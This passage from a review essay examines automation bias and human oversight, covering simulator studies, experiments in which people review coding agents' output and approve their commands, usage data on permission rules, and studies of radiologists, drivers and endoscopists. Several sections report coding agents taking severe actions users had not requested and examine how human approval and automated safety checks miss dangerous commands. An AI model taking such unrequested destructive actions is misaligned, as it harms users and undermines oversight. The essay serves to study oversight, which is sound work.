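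Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured the return to manual control, and it found no significant effect. It is therefore the pool's only test on professionals of the more worrying half of the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later accepted in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback.

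But these null results are weak evidence against the effect. In 2024, the situation awareness researcher Mica Endsley pointed out that one of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three per condition. The 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14), so the ranking method treated it as a tie.

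Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that ranking systems by level of automation helps the people who design or use them. Several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and then dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. This is a fair criticism of levels as a design tool, but a ranking that doesn't help designers can still predict, on average, who will struggle when the automation stops.

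### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning traced their disillusionment to simulator studies at the Halden Reactor Project, some from the 1990s. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a direct test of the lumberjack effect's predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room.

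Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a computerised procedure system. Each session began with a routine test of 16 pilot valves in the system that relieves excess pressure. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew were supposed to close a separate block valve to stop the loss of coolant. They were supposed to do the same when a further fault and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again.

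More automation did not significantly worsen crews' handling of the failure or change their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when an aid disappears or gives wrong advice. Their most important objection was that the aid worked throughout the study and only the plant failed. A better aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether routine and failure performance trade off.

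Wickens and colleagues also questioned the awareness measure. After each session, operators rated how important various process readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts'. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Wickens and colleagues thought the study gave this too little weight. Finally, eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference.

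In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more test scenarios, which they calculated gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect, and again found no significant difference in response time or task performance. That figure depends on the assumed size of the effect, so they could still have missed a modest decline. But the result largely answers the complaint that they had too little data to detect a large effect.

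Their defence of the awareness measure is less convincing. They objected that the meta-analysis had itself accepted very indirect measures of awareness. This is true, but it weakens the other side's evidence without strengthening their own. They later suggested that the operators' reports might simply reflect a dislike of unfamiliar automation. That is possible, but professional operators may also notice a weakness that one set of scenarios does not reveal.

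### What counts as an automation failure

Testing more crews could not have settled whether the stuck valve counted as an automation failure. The procedure system was working, but it could not go on to the next step because the valve had not closed. Skraaning and Jamieson address this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers little besides a sudden, unexplained loss of function. Wickens's broad definition includes any case in which automation does not do what the person expects.

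They proposed three classes of failure. In an elementary failure, part of the automation breaks, loses power or contains a programming error, as when the claims system crashes. In a systemic failure, the automation may run as designed but do harm because of something connected to it, such as a faulty sensor. The claims system would fail this way if it correctly applied its rules to a wrong date from the address register. In an interaction breakdown, the design misleads people or conceals what the system is doing, as when the claims system's letter gives a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

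The distinction matters for slow harm because people notice when a system crashes, but a system can process bad data for months without attracting attention. Experimenters have mostly studied sudden failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving, sorted the failures into these classes, and found only two studies that had used a systemic failure.

The journal published 15 commentaries, and several would have defined or classified automation failures differently. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered a complementary classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error*. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a whole system of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept as the boundaries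 of the system expand, and saw benefits in accepting more than one definition. Mumaw (2024) argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that human factors specialists' main job is to ensure the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation "performs as designed" and still contributes to an accident.

Endsley made the most serious objection, that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the three classes. Skraaning and Jamieson did not claim to have such evidence, and said they were running simulator studies of systemic failures to get it. There is some reason to think the kind of failure matters, since participants in the study by Foroughi and colleagues overlooked misses much more often than false alarms. But misses and false alarms do not correspond to the three classes, so that finding does not show whether people respond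 differently to them.

Endsley also reopened the argument about the nuclear study. She agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that a stuck valve was a realistic failure, and so rejected Wickens and colleagues' main objection, but she largely shared their others. She added that crews who had seen one valve stick would expect another. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of conditions, and that some crews never worked out that they should close the block valve.

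Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect predicts. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes trouble more likely, but that competing tasks, training or clearer displays can offset this. On that reading, a few null results are to be expected. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, which should therefore hold for licensed crews. Endsley's reading is more reasonable for a claim about human behaviour, but it makes the claim harder to refute unless its supporters state in advance when the effect should appear and how large it should be.

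She also cited Gawron's review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents, counting problems with situation awareness or being out of the loop in 58 percent of them. These cases show that professionals do lose track of automated systems, but not that a higher degree of automation made this more likely, because the review has no matching count of uneventful flights or of flights with less automation.

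A better test would give professional crews an aid that recommends a wrong step, assign different crews to different degrees of automation, and also measure routine performance. Each crew could take part only once, because it would be on guard after the first wrong step. If 60 percent of crews noticed the error with a less automated aid and 40 percent with a more automated one, an experimenter would need about 95 crews in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The nuclear study had eight crews in total, so researchers would probably have to run the same scenario at several simulators and combine the results, this time recording how large the effects were.

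## Controlled experiments with AI assistants and agents

In the monitoring experiments, participants knew what a fault would look like, either a gauge outside its normal range or a reading that contradicted the diagnosis. Someone reviewing finished work from an AI system must first think of what could be wrong with it. Recent experiments have found that people often approve faulty work even when they have nothing else to do. The evidence that people defer to AI too much is more mixed, because in some studies they also rejected a lot of correct advice.

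### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent and six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and visibly failing code for the third. Participants could not hand over a task until the code passed a set of automatic checks. They could not see the contents of the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. The code with the silent defect passed, while the visibly failing code did not, and a comment beside the failed checks pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

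The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79 percent) where the defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it was a poor guide to whether they had.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Working more slowly may have helped them find defects, but they must have spent some of the extra time repairing them.

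More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching an agent's mistakes.

### One defect step by step

One task was to write a function that merges overlapping classes in a room's timetable. Two classes overlap if the second starts before the first ends. The agent's code also merged them if the second started exactly when the first ended, because it used "less than or equal to" where the brief required "less than". A class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 therefore became a single class from 9 to 11.

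Most obvious tests would miss this. The code correctly merges classes that run from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 9:30 to 10:30, and keeps apart classes that run from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 11:00 to 12:00. The error appears only when one class ends exactly when the next begins. Reading the code might not help either, since programmers often do want to merge time slots that touch, and the line looks wrong only to someone who remembers the brief. One of the 12 participants who received this defect fixed it.

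In another task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored them. Nine of 12 participants fixed the defect, perhaps because a refund is an obvious thing to test. The overall success rate of 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. They had not noticed during piloting that the tasks differed so much in difficulty.

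### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did in each task. Their counts account for all 43 unresolved defects.

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
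| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 tasks, participants did more checking than the rules required. General checks included rerunning the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Such checks take effort and leave a record of activity, but they seldom expose a specific mistake.

The experiment is weaker evidence about complacency. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants never saw a long run of good work that might have led them to relax. They may have brought habits from their ordinary use of AI. One of 12 people the researchers interviewed beforehand described checking an AI's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. But the programmers' results mainly show that checking finished code is hard. Some also had little reason to try, and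 one said the tasks felt low-stakes.

### After a visible failure

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people scrutinise the next piece of work, and that this effect fades after a single success. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

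Another result also casts doubt on the size of the difference. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra scrutiny had simply faded, the rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9 percent. Adjusting for task difficulty did not remove the difference between the two groups, so chance or differences between the participants may explain part of the fall. The effect of an early failure also lasted much longer among Reichenbach and colleagues' students.

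Feedback seems to have helped more. After the first round, participants saw the results of their three solutions, and their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They were no more likely to check beyond the minimum, but they recognised the defect more often. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap" in the questions. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Few overseers outside the experiment receive a full list of their mistakes within the hour. Even with feedback, participants left about half of the silent defects in place, and their confidence hardly changed.

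### A dangerous command among routine requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, so the developer reviews individual actions many times a day rather than a finished program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of approval with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

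Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. An automated check that reviews each action and blocks those it classes as risky stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automated check's performance did not change with session length.

The testers were a poor backstop for the automated check. They refused only six of the commands it allowed, about 5 percent of what it had missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

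The fall during the session is consistent with approval fatigue, and the vigilance decrement may contribute. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command. If people who approve requests quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request, some of the fall reflects who was still being tested late in a session rather than a drop in attention.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command would have done them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything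 would have scored 100 percent.

Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product that would make the automated check the default for most subscribers. Only a very large bias could account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6 percent figure may be a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work.

### Does better AI make people try less?

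An earlier experiment varied the quality of the AI and measured how hard people worked. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 CVs each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the CVs from an international survey that tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. One group had no AI. The other recruiters received AI recommendations that were right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or almost always, and they knew which level of accuracy they had.

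Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each CV without AI, about 30 seconds with the 75 percent AI, and about 19 seconds with the 85 percent AI. The number of sections they opened did not differ significantly. Recruiters worked longer with the worse AI than with the better one, as the theory section predicts, but the better AI did not clearly reduce effort compared with no AI. The worse AI may have slowed recruiters down by giving them another opinion to weigh.

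Dell'Acqua concluded that a firm may get better decisions by giving its staff a less accurate AI, but the evidence is weak. Recruiters made the right decision on about 75 percent of CVs with the worse AI and 74 percent with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher on a ten-point measure that also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only marginally significant.

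The recruiters who used the 85 percent AI would also have done better by following every recommendation without reading any CVs. They would have been right about 85 percent of the time instead of 74, so their overrides must have done more harm than good. Even the recruiters whose AI was almost perfect, and who had been told so, rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations, and they too would have done better by accepting them all.

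This does not make blind deference a good policy in general, because these recruiters were judging mathematical ability from a few lines of background and had little to add. An overseer who can open a file that disproves the AI's decision has more to contribute.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In a different kind of experiment, researchers plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

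Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent. The evidence against the wrong suggestion was in the image they were reading, so those who gave the wrong rating either overlooked it or dismissed it.

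The AI was not real, and the review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a system in use. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy and how much the correct ones raised it.

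*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten readers from the British breast screening programme performed with and without a commercial AI. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the AI and read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong, 14 in which it had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm. Readers detected 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39 percent when they worked with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images when they had the AI.

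The AI's false alarms produced the opposite result. Readers correctly cleared 21 percent of these women when working alone and 39 percent with the AI, although its suggestion was wrong each time. Deferring to the AI would have lowered that percentage. Readers may have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would reduce both the cancers they found and their unnecessary recalls. All the readers worked without the AI first, so the order of the two rounds could explain some of the change.

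Other studies of radiologists have been more favourable to AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI, and there was no evidence that they read faster. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too* describes a study, published a week after Taib and colleagues' full paper, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. These results are compatible with those showing harm, because an AI that is usually right can raise average accuracy while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong, as the diagnostic aid did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

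### Replications, smaller effects and null results

Errors from language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the experimenters planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the rest. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the gap on them was about 23 percentage points.

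Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. But every group had access to it, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, as Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when a diagnostic aid was right and 40 percent when it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the cases the aid gets wrong are also harder for people to diagnose.

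Experiments avoid this problem if they record each person's own answer before showing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25 percent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. In another 29 assessments, correct advice led an expert to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often experts were misled, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

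*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) used a similar design to compare cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. In both samples, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. In both experiments, people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less ready to defer. *What is Human in Judgment* also did not test what people do when an AI fails to raise an alert, the kind of error that Foroughi and colleagues' participants overlooked most.

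*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The trial found no sign of deference. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors who had no such help, which is good evidence that they were not copying the chatbot wholesale. The comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, because comparing notes does not identify which assessments were wrong.

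The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four null results came from experts doing tasks that resembled their jobs. Five of the nine positive studies used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Motivation cannot be the whole explanation, because the screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study were also experts doing familiar work. The null results do not come only from small studies, either. Positive results also come from professionals, as in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

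Skill in the task protects people to some extent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of a set of brain scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 percent when an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63 percent of the scans either way. The study had only nine readers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that further training had a strong protective effect among 20 radiology residents. These results and those for programmers make it likely that skilled people are harder to mislead, but the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

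### What changes when the output is a finished piece of work

Several findings from the older experiments recur. People overlook errors they could have found, and some look at the evidence without recognizing what it means. This happened in five programmers' tasks and in some of the diagnoses in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. Refusals also fell during Anthropic's sessions, which resembles the late-session decline that Molloy and Parasuraman found.

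The role of competing work is different. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, but the programmers left 61 percent of silent defects in place even though they had no other task. A faulty gauge is plain to anyone who looks at it, whereas a reviewer sees the timetable error only after thinking of two classes that share a boundary. The reviewer therefore has to create the evidence as well as read it. This makes an absent signal harder to distinguish from an unread one, because the defect was in the code throughout but was effectively invisible to a beginner who could not have thought of the right test.

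Counting a reviewer's actions is also a less reliable measure of attention than it was in the simulators, where experimenters knew which readings mattered. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 62 percent of their time without typing when they fixed a silent defect, and 43 percent when they did not. They were probably reading or thinking during that time, so an employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes would reward the wrong ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful repairs from failed ones.

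Reviewers can now also ask the system to check its own work. Some of the programmers asked the agent to write tests or look for unusual cases, then relied on the results. This can work if the reviewer understands what the tests cover, but an agent that has misread the brief may write tests based on the same misreading. Similarly, the best models in Kelly and colleagues' study tended to repeat their errors when asked the same question again.

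Correcting finished work also takes effort. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described by Bengio and colleagues, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Resetting a gauge in the flight simulation took one key press, but a reviewer who finds a flaw in an agent's program may have to rewrite part of it, or explain the problem to the agent and check again. The programmers had recognised four of the defects they left unresolved.

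Like the simulator studies, most of these experiments contained far more errors than an overseer of a good system would see. Anthropic's experiment, with one dangerous command among dozens of requests, is the closest to the claims office, and its participants caught the smallest share of errors. However, the dangerous command was visible in the request, unlike the mistake behind a wrong refusal.

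Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, and so need to supervise it while it works. The programming experiment supports the first claim for subtle defects, but not for obvious ones such as the missing refunds. The second claim is less certain. Anthropic's testers reviewed actions before they ran, and most approved the dangerous one. Watching the agent write the timetable function might not have helped either, because "less than or equal to" looks as reasonable while the agent is typing it as it does in the finished code.

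## Observation at work: usage records, clinical data and surveys

Researchers who observe ordinary work can usually count what people checked but not what they missed, because nobody has planted errors in it. But they do see people who have real stakes and have had weeks or months to form habits. Records from coding agents and cars mostly show people giving automation more freedom, and sometimes less attention, as they get used to it.

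### What developers approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for individual requests at 93 percent. If Anthropic counted requests the same way both times, the refusal rate had fallen by more than half.

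Users may reject plans more often because they pay more attention to them, but plans also give them more to object to, so the contrast does not resolve the usual ambiguity of approval rates. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 sessions and classified each decision by who had made it. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Someone reading a plan probably already has a view on it, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A request to run the project's tests gives users little to disagree with.

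Many developers have also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with very broad rules could be about 48 percent or about 24 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

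The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the requests that still reached a person. Users who have stopped reviewing routine requests should see riskier ones on average, and the most trusting users contribute few requests to the figure. Both effects should raise the rejection rate, yet it is only 3 percent.

Granting standing permission for commands that are easy to undo can be sensible rather than complacent, and it saves attention for other commands. A rule that allows any Python program is harder to defend, because it covers a script that deletes a customer database as well as one that tidies up formatting.

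### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated check on real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 for severity. The agent did something scoring 7 or higher for severity that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those under the automated check.

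These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not show the overall risk of serious harm under either arrangement. If developers ran 100,000 sessions under each arrangement, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the automated ones, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones, so the automated check would have the worse record. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged or graded under each arrangement.

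Developers also chose which arrangement to use, and Anthropic advises them to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Developers who follow that advice do their riskiest work under manual approval, which would raise the 6.3 percent figure even if they reviewed well.

The grading may favour the automated check too. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of the check had let through, and found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The grading model had to make a similar judgement. If it tends to make the same mistake, it will have recorded some of the harm under the automated check as something the user wanted.

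The comparison is better evidence that requiring approval does not reliably prevent serious harm. In the manual sessions that the model graded as harmful, either someone approved the action or a standing permission allowed it.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval (full auto-approval) in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

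Anthropic thinks auto-approval has risen because users have found a better way to supervise, though the rise could also be learned carelessness. New users who must approve every command can refuse one before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

Users' reasons for interrupting give this second reading only limited support. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's breakdown, in which 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help. Experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns alone, according to the same article, although they may have watched some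 of those turns closely. If they interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns.

Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a sign that the agent needed less help, and the rise among its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both explanations are reasonable, but if good supervision can produce either a rise or a fall, counting interruptions is not a way to detect bad supervision.

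Experience may not have caused either change. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. To choose between the two readings, Anthropic would need to know how often the agent made mistakes during auto-approved work and how often users caught them.

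### Pushing back on what shows

Judging by independent logs, developers who approve commands freely may still examine the results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects whose developers had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But after about 46 percent of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed.

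Developers can only object to problems they notice, however. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that went into the project. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything. Code with a security vulnerability usually runs normally, so the vulnerability is a silent failure unless someone looks for it.

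Developers also kept more of the agent's output when it wrote nearly everything (65 percent) than when they shared the writing (56 percent). Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The vulnerabilities are evidence of less scrutiny but do not prove it, because developers may hand different kinds of projects to the agent and scanners of this type raise false alarms.

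Failures also draw little comment in ordinary chatbot conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. By the model's labels, 63 percent contained a failure, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed the failure and left without comment, since in most of the conversations the user sent only one message. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign from the user fell to 50 percent.

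Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, which failed much less often. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but no user had read the new answers, so none could have objected. These results are therefore evidence about the models' errors, not about people's attention.

### A month with a partly automated car

Driving studies can record attention more directly, because a camera can show whether a driver is holding food. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied partial automation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab.

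IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which researchers lent a Volvo to 29 volunteers for four weeks each. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The first two groups, of ten drivers each, were more distracted in their second two weeks with the system than in their first two. The third group, of nine, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout the month.

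The third group was surprisingly distracted, given that it had the newest version of the attention reminders. But Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues had also changed their recruitment to favour people who drove a lot on highways, where the automation works best. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), they suggest that seeing the automation perform well so often may have led these drivers to become distracted sooner. They could not separate the explanations, because both the software and the recruitment had changed and each group had nine or ten drivers.

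An earlier trial indicates that the degree of automation matters. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the Volvo system as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Drivers who used only adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering, took their hands off the wheel no more often than when driving manually.

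A second study with AgeLab followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. If Autopilot did not detect hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent and escalations fell by 64 percent.

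The recordings showed that, around the reminders, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. A safety manager who tracked only escalations would have wrongly concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive. The reminders were also a poor measure of attention, because about half appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. One of the 14 drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so averages from this group can depend heavily on one person.

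By contrast, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* reports that drivers in its experimental sessions had a heavier workload with partial automation than without it. The sessions measured workload with a detection response task, in which people respond to a repeated signal while driving and slower responses indicate a heavier workload. The foundation interprets the result as a sign that drivers may have been paying more attention to their surroundings, but they may also have been working to keep track of the automation. Unlike the IIHS volunteers, who used a borrowed car in their everyday lives, these drivers were taking part in a structured test.

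Neither of the month-long studies establishes that automation alone caused the extra distraction. Drivers decide when to switch it on, and they may do so on easy roads where they would have relaxed anyway. The studies were also too small to measure crashes. Drivers who were distracted 30 percent of the time were breaking the system's rules, but nobody calculated how much attention the actual risk required.

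### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A study from Poland looked at what happens when doctors used to working with an AI have to work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A missed adenoma is a silent failure that may not be discovered for years, if ever.

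*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

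| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4 percent |
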